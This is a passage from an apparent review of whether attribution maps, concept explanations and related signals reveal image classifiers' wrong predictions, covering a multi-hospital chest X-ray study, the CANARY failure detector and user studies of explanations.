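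| Covered area | Great white shark | Killer whale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 78.4% |
| Seal | 11.8% | 53.5% |
| Seal and boat | 43.9% | 24.2% |
| Seal, boat and less prominent highlighted areas | 58.7% | 12.9% |

The network still predicted "killer whale" without the seal, so the seal alone was not the cause. Levin and colleagues suspect that the network associates the combination of a sea animal and a man-made structure with killer whales, because many killer whale photographs in ImageNet contain such structures. When they pasted the seal and boat into 40 other shark photographs, the probability of killer whale rose in 39 of them, though only by 3.75% on average.

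They also report that as they covered more of the photograph, the top ten filters' saliency fell by 80%. They take this as confirmation that the highlighted areas drive those filters. However, $1-p_t$ fell from 0.96 to 0.41 over the same steps, which alone would reduce the gradients by 57% and the standardised values by more.

A larger test avoids this problem by measuring the classifier's probabilities. Levin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training images and examined its errors on the other half. They covered the most highlighted areas outside the box around the labelled object. On average, this raised the probability of the true class and lowered that of the wrong class. Covering the same number of random pixels outside the box had no significant effect, so some of these errors depended on the object's surroundings. The procedure needs the true label to compute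 the loss, so it can't be used to find new errors after deployment, only to diagnose known ones.

### Concepts behind a wrong prediction

Single features often mix several meanings, so some methods look for combinations of features, called concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, recommend non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the feature vector $\mathbf a(x)$ of each image of a class as a sum of a few fixed patterns $\mathbf v_i$, in amounts $u_i(x)$ that can't be negative. At the last layer before the class scores, this gives

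$$\mathbf a(x)\approx\sum_i u_i(x)\,\mathbf v_i,\qquad s_k(x)\approx b_k+\sum_i u_i(x)\,(\mathbf v_i\cdot\mathbf w_k)$$

where $\mathbf w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$ and $b_k$ is a constant. Each term in the second sum is one concept's contribution to the class score. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives exactly these terms.

Earlier concept methods gave each concept one importance score for a whole class. But the concepts most important to a class may not be the ones that explain a particular error, so Fel and colleagues compute importance separately for each image. They group images by their most important concept and calculate the network's accuracy in each group. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was "a pile of round, yellow objects", the network was right only 40% of the time.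 They also trace the misclassification of an orange to the texture of its peel, and the misclassification of a cathedral roof to a shape like a lemon wedge.

The roof example also shows that the method misses some of what influenced the network, because its concepts come from images of lemons and it can describe a cathedral only in those terms. The approximation is rough even on images of the class itself, with a relative error of 0.57 for ResNet-50 in Fel and colleagues' tests on ten ImageNet classes.

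A concept's contribution to the predicted class can also mislead in the same way as a single-class map, because the concept may support a rival class just as much. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, attribute the margin between two classes instead. With a linear last layer, the contribution of concept $i$ to the margin between classes $a$ and $b$ is

$$u_i(x)\,\mathbf v_i\cdot(\mathbf w_a-\mathbf w_b)$$

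Visser and colleagues tried this with ten concepts per class on a ResNet-50. One of the concepts found in beagle photographs favoured "English foxhound" over "beagle". Another was important for recognising beagles but did little to distinguish them from foxhounds. When they split each contribution into its effects on the two class scores, several concepts raised both scores, as the husky's face supported both wolf and husky in the earlier example. More of the concepts favoured beagle when the rival class was Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagle less often.

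To check the ranking, Visser and colleagues removed the top two concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the margin in the expected direction more than removing random concepts did. The ranking's advantage over ordinary class importance was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. The test is easier to pass than it looks, because Fel and colleagues prove that, at the last layer, ranking concepts by contribution is optimal for removal tests on the approximated features, though this doesn't guarantee success on the original features, which Visser and colleagues used. They advise relying on the order and sign of the contributions more than on their size.

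They also define two averages over a group of images, one that keeps the signs and one that uses absolute values. Reporting both shows whether positive and negative values cancel. Visser and colleagues averaged over all images that the network called beagle, without separating correct predictions from wrong ones. One could make that split with the same concepts, but concepts extracted separately for different classes don't correspond to each other, so concept 2 for beagles is unrelated to concept 2 for foxhounds.

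Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, choose the words of an explanation automatically. They fit a linear map from the classifier's features to those of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each of 130 candidate phrases, they find the change in the classifier's features that would make the image match the phrase better, and calculate how fast the predicted class's score rises in that direction. For a jay misclassified as a little blue heron, the top phrase was "wetland habitat", which fits the heron's training photographs. Two earlier methods gave "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior".

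On 100 misclassified images per network, the phrases chosen by Yamauchi and colleagues scored higher than those of the earlier methods for all five networks tested. For ResNet-50, the average score was 0.069, compared with 0.035 for the best alternative. But Yamauchi and colleagues use this same score to choose the phrases, so a high value is unsurprising.

The score is also a gradient, so it measures what would raise the heron score, not what produced it. With a linear last layer, the gradient of the heron score is the same for every photograph. In addition, 100 of the 130 phrases come from a language model that received only the name of the predicted class. "Wetland habitat" could therefore rank highly even for a photograph of a jay in a garden.

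## Testing whether attribution maps can flag wrong predictions

If attribution maps differ between right and wrong predictions, they could be used to flag new predictions that a person should check. The most commonly proposed difference is that the map misses the object when the network is wrong.

### Reports of stray maps on errors

Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to classify brain MRI images as one of three tumour types or "no tumour". The maps highlighted the tumour when predictions were confident and correct. When predictions were wrong, the maps reportedly tended to spread across the image or shift away from the tumour. Sharma didn't measure either pattern, and the paper's eight examples all show correct predictions. Each network misclassified about 40 of the 1,112 test images,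 few enough that Sharma could have counted how many of those maps missed the tumour.

Another problem with the transformer's maps is that they come from attention rollout, which combines the weights that the network's layers give to each patch of the image. Kibria and Lafond (2026) point out in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* that this method produces the same map for every class. If the transformer mistakes one type of tumour for another, the map can't show what favoured the wrong type.

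*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) includes attribution maps for both correct and wrong predictions. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network to classify hair in photographs of celebrities, then randomly picked two correctly classified faces and two misclassified ones. Judging by eye, they found that maps from four attribution methods mostly highlighted the hair on the correct pair and the eyes, noses and mouths on the misclassified pair. If two of the four photographs had maps on the face for reasons unrelated to correctness, there would still be a 1 in 6 chance that those two were the errors. One of the five classes was also "bald", which leaves little hair to highlight.

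A better reason to expect maps to stray from the object on wrong predictions is that some errors depend on its surroundings, as Levin and colleagues found by covering highlighted areas outside the object. But a network that puts more attribution on the object isn't always more accurate. Kibria and Lafond compared two transformers trained to recognise bird species, one of which had first learned to caption the photographs. The captioning network's maps put less attribution on the background (61% against 69%), but it was slightly less accurate (84.7% against 85.7%). In the example maps, the researchers saw this difference in attribution on both right and wrong predictions.

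### Ranking errors, and the confidence to beat

Failure detection means ranking predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, without seeing the labels. A network's confidence already does this to some extent, because it tends to be lower on errors. A statistic computed from the attribution map is therefore useful only if it, alone or combined with confidence, ranks errors better than confidence alone. The comparison has to use new images.

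One measure of a ranking is the AUC, with right and wrong predictions in place of positive and negative images. For failure detection it is written $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$, and for a score $\kappa$ it counts ties as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_f=P(\kappa_{\text{right}}>\kappa_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12\,P(\kappa_{\text{right}}=\kappa_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to have the higher scores. Take five photographs that a network called wolf, in order of confidence:

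| Confidence | Prediction | Error rate among this photograph and those above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Right | 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 50% |
| 0.80 | Right | 33% |
| 0.70 | Right | 25% |
| 0.60 | Wrong | 40% |

Three right and two wrong predictions make six pairs. The right prediction has the higher confidence in four of them, so $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ is 0.67.

The last column gives the risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system accepts instead of passing to a person, and risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. Accepting the top three photographs gives a coverage of 60% and a risk of 33%. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average of the risks, 0.30 here, and a lower value is better.

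AURC depends on both the number of errors and how well the score ranks them. Even a perfect ranking of these five photographs would have an AURC of 0.13, because two of the predictions are wrong. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) therefore subtracts this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is 0.17 in the example. It also reports AUGRC, which divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of predictions instead of the number accepted.

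Without such a correction, comparing AURC values across studies can be misleading. Sharma's tumour classifiers have an AURC of about 0.01, while a chest X-ray network has values of 0.35 to 0.52, but only 4% of the tumour predictions were wrong, compared with about half to two thirds of the X-ray predictions.

### A test at three sites

The X-ray figures come from a November 2026 study in which Chapagai and colleagues tested whether attribution maps reveal a model's errors on X-rays from a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both models on X-rays from other NIH patients, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

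The networks classify each of up to 12 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, as present or absent. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding is one decision, which makes 303,768 decisions per network. The margin in this study is the score for a finding minus its decision threshold, which the researchers had tuned on NIH data. A positive margin means the network flags the finding as present.

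| Site | X-rays | Source of labels | Flags (convolutional / transformer) | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 21,834 | Text of radiology reports | 19,862 / 20,214 | 64% / 66% |
| Stanford | 720 | Three or five radiologists | 480 / 679 | 47% / 49% |
| Hanoi | 3,000 | Five radiologists | 1,160 / 1,502 | 57% / 63% |

The thresholds transferred badly between hospitals. The convolutional network detected 42% of the cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but less than 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked patients there with oedema above those without it fairly well. Because the mix of errors differed between hospitals, a warning about individual predictions would have been especially useful.

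To summarise a map, the researchers used its anatomical enrichment, the share of attribution that falls on the chest divided by the chest's share of the image:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}A(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}A(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

Here $A(u)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $u$, $\Omega$ is the whole image, and $R$ is the chest region, which a segmentation network found by outlining the lungs and heart. If attribution is spread evenly over the image, the enrichment $E$ is 1. If the chest fills half the image and receives 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. Dividing by the chest's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

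Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses in advance:

- For the same finding, maps are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital than at NIH.
- Correct flags have higher enrichment than false alarms.
- At a new hospital, adding enrichment to the network's confidence improves failure detection.

The Grad-CAM maps changed between hospitals. For the convolutional network, five of the six findings with enough flags had less concentrated maps at Stanford, as did four of ten in Hanoi, and none had more concentrated maps. The pooled medians moved by only about 0.01 because a change in the mix of findings masked this drop in concentration. The transformer's maps shifted in both directions. A hospital could use such shifts to notice that its images differ from the training images, but not to identify wrong predictions.

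### Enrichment against confidence

Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags had stray maps (enrichment below 1), although 64% of its flags at NIH were wrong. Checking for stray maps would therefore have caught fewer than 5% of the false alarms at NIH, even if every stray map had belonged to an error.

The table shows $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ for flags. The last two columns combine several signals with a logistic regression. The researchers fitted it on half of the NIH test patients and evaluated it on the other half and at the other hospitals. The "mirror gap" is the difference between the network's probabilities for an X-ray and its mirror image, and a small gap counts as a sign of reliability.

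| Network and site | Enrichment | Margin | Margin and mirror gap | Margin, mirror gap and enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
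| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment was close to chance in five of the six rows and worse than the margin in all six. Adding it to the other two signals gained at most 0.005, and no 95% interval for the gain extended above 0.011 for either network at any site.

Adding enrichment made the convolutional network's error detector worse on the Hanoi data. In the NIH data, predictions with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often after adjusting for the margin and the mirror gap, so the regression gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). The relation was reversed in the Hanoi data, so this weight shifted the ranking in the wrong direction.

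Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal, but enrichment alone was statistically indistinguishable from chance at NIH (interval 0.468 to 0.502). The mirror gap also transferred badly, lowering the score in Hanoi from 0.685 to 0.669 before enrichment was added. Part of the problem is therefore the general difficulty of fitting a combination at one hospital and using it at another. But when the researchers refitted the combination on labelled cases from Hanoi, enrichment received a positive weight and still raised the score by only 0.009 (interval −0.008 to 0.024).

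If the hospitals in Hanoi had kept only the half of the convolutional network's flags with the largest margins, the share of false alarms would have fallen from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have reduced it only to 50%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment would have raised it slightly, from 64% to 65%.

### How the mix of findings produced the reversal

Enrichment looked informative in Hanoi, at 0.618, but much of that probably comes from pooling different findings. At NIH, the convolutional network's maps had a median enrichment of 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung). The heart fills a large part of the chest region, so this difference has little to do with correctness.

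Enlarged hearts made up 3% of the flags at NIH but 15% in Hanoi. The network flagged 179 enlarged hearts in Hanoi and the radiologists found 309, so most of those flags were probably right. Infiltration made up 17% of the flags in Hanoi. The network flagged 195 cases and the radiologists found only 58, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. Pooling these two findings is enough to make concentrated maps look more reliable, even if enrichment doesn't predict which enlarged-heart flags are right.

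The researchers checked this by comparing right and wrong flags for one finding at one site at a time. For the convolutional network, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 such comparisons, while the margin did so in 14. For the transformer, enrichment beat chance in none of 23 comparisons and was significantly worse than chance in 6, while the margin beat chance in 18. This analysis was exploratory, and most of the intervals were about 0.2 wide, so a modest effect for a particular finding remains possible.

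The mix of findings may be only part of the explanation. Some "false alarms" at NIH were probably real findings that the radiology reports didn't mention, and their maps would look like those of correct flags. The X-ray views also differ, since all the Hanoi X-rays were taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH X-rays were taken from front to back.

### Missed findings

When the network doesn't flag a finding, the possible error is a miss. The convolutional network's misses had more concentrated maps than its correct negatives, so enrichment was informative here, but in the opposite direction from the one the researchers had expected for flags. $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, or 0.649, 0.700 and 0.779 with the score reversed.

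Chapagai and colleagues interpret this as a near miss, in which the evidence for the finding was strong and in the right place but fell just short of the threshold. The margin already captures most of this, with values of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842, though at Stanford the reversed enrichment did just as well.

Maps also added the most to the detection of misses. When the researchers refitted the combination at Stanford, enrichment improved this detection by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. In Hanoi, the gain was 0.024 for the convolutional network. Nothing in the NIH data suggested these gains, since enrichment had a weight of almost zero there. A hospital would need its own labelled cases to benefit, and the researchers think those cases would be better used to reset the thresholds.

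### Whether better maps would have helped

Grad-CAM locates findings imprecisely. On Stanford X-rays that radiologists had also marked, the peak of the map fell inside the outlined finding 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' own points. But the maps did depend on what the networks had learned, since replacing the last layer's weights with random ones produced almost unrelated maps.

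The researchers also computed LIME and SHAP maps for the flags on up to 500 X-rays per site. For the convolutional network, enrichment rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP, much as it had with Grad-CAM. For the transformer, both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. The reversal therefore isn't specific to Grad-CAM, though a change in the mix of findings would affect all three methods.

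A larger gap is that enrichment is a coarse summary. A map that highlights the wrong lung gets as high a score as one that highlights the tumour, because both lie inside the chest. A detector can't measure overlap with the tumour, because the tumour's location is unknown, but it could use regions smaller than the whole chest. The study tested neither finer summaries nor attribution methods designed for transformers.

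### Why a class activation map adds up to the class score

The convolutional network has the design for which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced class activation maps, so the link between the map and the score is exact. With $H\times W$ positions and a constant $b_k$ (the bias), the score for class $k$ is

$$s_k=b_k+\sum_j w_j^k\,\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}F_j(u,v)$$

Swapping the order of the two sums gives

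$$s_k-b_k=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\sum_j w_j^k F_j(u,v)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}A_k(u,v)$$

because the inner sum is the class activation map $A_k(u,v)$. The map's total is therefore $HW(s_k-b_k)$. In this study the grid was 10 by 10, so a map always added up to 100 times the score minus the bias. Its total can't provide a second opinion on the prediction, because anyone who knows the score can already calculate it.

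Maps could still help detect errors, because the score fixes only the total attribution, not where it falls. Suppose two flags have the same score, and each map has no negative values and adds up to 50. If the chest fills half the image, a map with 45 of the 50 on the chest has an enrichment of 1.8, while a map with 25 on the chest has an enrichment of 1. The margin is the same, so only the map could show that one of the flags relies on something outside the body, such as a label in the corner.

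Grad-CAM's ReLU further weakens the link between a map's total and the net evidence for a finding, because it removes the evidence against the finding. Before the ReLU, a map with 60 units of evidence for a finding and 10 against it has the same total as one with 50 for and none against, but afterward their totals are 60 and 50.

Experiments are therefore needed to show whether location helps. Among the flags, enrichment was almost unrelated to margin size, with rank correlations between -0.15 and 0.15. Enrichment did provide information that the margin did not, but that information had little to do with correctness. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm needs strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. Similarly, if a network mistook a husky for a wolf because of the husky's face, the attribution map would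 highlight the animal.

### Confidence scores built from maps

An attribution-based confidence score is a number computed from an attribution map to judge how reliable a prediction is, alone or alongside the network's own confidence. Enrichment is one example. Chapagai and colleagues also mention earlier work that combined explanation quality with confidence to decide when to hand a case to a person, which reported marginal gains on a single dataset.

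Some scores of this kind may look successful only because they measure confidence in another form. Suppose the score is the total strength of the loss gradient. The true label is unknown, so the loss is computed as if the predicted class were correct. With two classes, the size of this gradient is the size of the margin gradient multiplied by one minus the predicted class's probability. If the margin gradients have the same size, the map of a prediction at 73% probability is more than five times as strong as that of one at 95%, and ranking predictions by how faint their maps are is the same as ranking them by confidence. Such a score could have a respectable $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ and still add nothing to confidence, which only a test that combines the two would reveal.

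Shin and Kim found the same problem with scores built from a network's internal features. On a vision transformer, comparing an image's features with those of its predicted class instead of those of the whole training set improved $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ by 0.056 when they used the feature score alone, but by only about 0.002 when they combined it with confidence. The comparison mostly measured how clearly the image belonged to its class, which the confidence already reflected.

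### Signals for confident errors

Confidence scores don't reveal errors that the network makes with high confidence. Shin and Kim trace part of this weakness to confidence being a single number. Their vision transformer represents each image with 768 features. For any image, a small change to the features changes the confidence fastest in one direction, and small changes in the 767 directions perpendicular to it have almost no effect. Two images can therefore have the same confidence but quite different features.

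Their method, CANARY, looks for warning signs in the features that matter least for telling the classes apart:

1. Take the training images that the network classified correctly, and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most.
2. Remove those directions from every image's features, and keep what is left.
3. For a new image, measure the distance from its leftover features to those of correctly classified images of the predicted class, using the 100th nearest one.
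4. Convert this distance and the confidence into percentiles among correct validation images, so that a low value marks an unusual image.
5. Combine the two percentiles, $s_r$ for the leftover features and $s_m$ for the confidence, into one score:

$$S=w\ln s_m+(1-w)\ln s_r$$

The researchers chose the weight $w$ using ordinary ImageNet images. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across the main networks, so confidence always had the larger weight. They then tested each of five networks on 77 sets of altered or unusual images, such as blurred photographs, drawings, and natural photographs that are hard for classifiers. CANARY matched or beat confidence on excess AURC in 382 of the 385 comparisons.

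On average, however, $\mathrm{AUROC}_f$ rose only from 0.854 to 0.855 on the vision transformer, from 0.853 to 0.858 on a ConvNeXt and from 0.832 to 0.841 on an EfficientNet. The X-ray study could not rule out gains of up to 0.011 from enrichment, a range that includes all three of these, so a small gain doesn't by itself make a signal worthless. CANARY's advantage is that it almost never made the ranking worse on new kinds of images, whereas enrichment did in Hanoi. But the two studies used very different images, and CANARY hasn't been tested on images from a new hospital.

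CANARY can also miss errors. If the network's features for a photograph of a husky are typical of a wolf, the leftover features will be too, and the distance will be small. Shin and Kim think that detecting such errors would require a signal from elsewhere, such as the raw image. An attribution map might provide one by showing that the network's evidence came mostly from snow, but people would need to have compared earlier predictions to know that snow is unreliable evidence.

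Repeated runs of a network offer another signal of wrong predictions. Sharma ran each tumour classifier 20 times with random parts of it switched off, averaged the probabilities, and measured how evenly they were spread over the four classes. The 5% of images with the most even spread, about 56 images, contained about half of each network's errors. Setting them aside raised accuracy from about 96% on all images to 98% on the rest. If stray maps occur on the same uncertain images, as Sharma suggests, they would add little to this signal.

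### What people do with maps of wrong predictions

A person might notice something in a map that a single statistic misses. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps, 47 of which compared people's performance with and without them. Maps improved performance in at least one condition in 55% of these 47 studies, made no difference in 70% and worsened it in 30%. The figures overlap because a study could report several results. Most participants were laypeople, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

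The results depended on the task. When people judged the network, for instance by predicting its answer or spotting a bias, maps usually helped more on wrong predictions than on right ones. When people classified the image themselves, maps helped only if the network was right. A map can draw attention to a useful part of the image, but it may also make a wrong prediction more convincing. In one study, doctors who saw maps became more likely to diagnose a disease in healthy patients.

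People also tend to trust a prediction when the map highlights a sensible part of the image. Müller cites several studies in which maps made people agree with the network more often but did not make them more accurate. In the X-ray study, almost all of the convolutional network's wrong flags had maps on the chest, so judging predictions this way would have caught few of these errors. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how radiologists would use the maps, but they cite a randomised study in which explanations did not offset the harm a biased model did to clinicians' decisions.

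Developers in one study assumed that the features highlighted on correct predictions were relevant and that those highlighted on errors were irrelevant. Anyone who compares maps by correctness with this assumption would miss a shortcut such as snow behind wolves, because it appears on correct predictions too.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps help people understand a network's mistakes. Their 1,150 online participants studied images together with the network's answers, and some also saw maps. They then had to predict the network's answers on new images without maps. The experiment used three sets of images: wolves and huskies, where the network relied on the background; two kinds of leaves that are hard for laypeople to tell apart; and ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. A score of 1 means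 that participants did as well as those who had studied the images without maps:

| Maps shown during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | ImageNet, half misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

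Grad-CAM was the most helpful method when the network relied on the background and the least helpful on the misclassified ImageNet photographs. With about 30 participants per condition, the small differences below 1 may be due to chance, but no method showed a benefit on the ImageNet photographs. Müller suggests that the maps failed because they looked almost identical for right and wrong predictions. The network was confusing two similar species of fox, and a map that highlights the fox doesn't help people predict which species the network will choose.

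These participants were learning to predict a network's behaviour, which is harder than deciding whether to accept one answer. For that simpler decision, the natural alternative to a map is the network's confidence score. Müller found that adding maps to a confidence score improved people's performance in some studies and had no effect or worsened it in others. In one study that compared maps with confidence scores, people who saw the scores agreed with the network more often when it was confident. People who saw maps agreed more often than usual with its unconfident predictions and less often with its confident ones.
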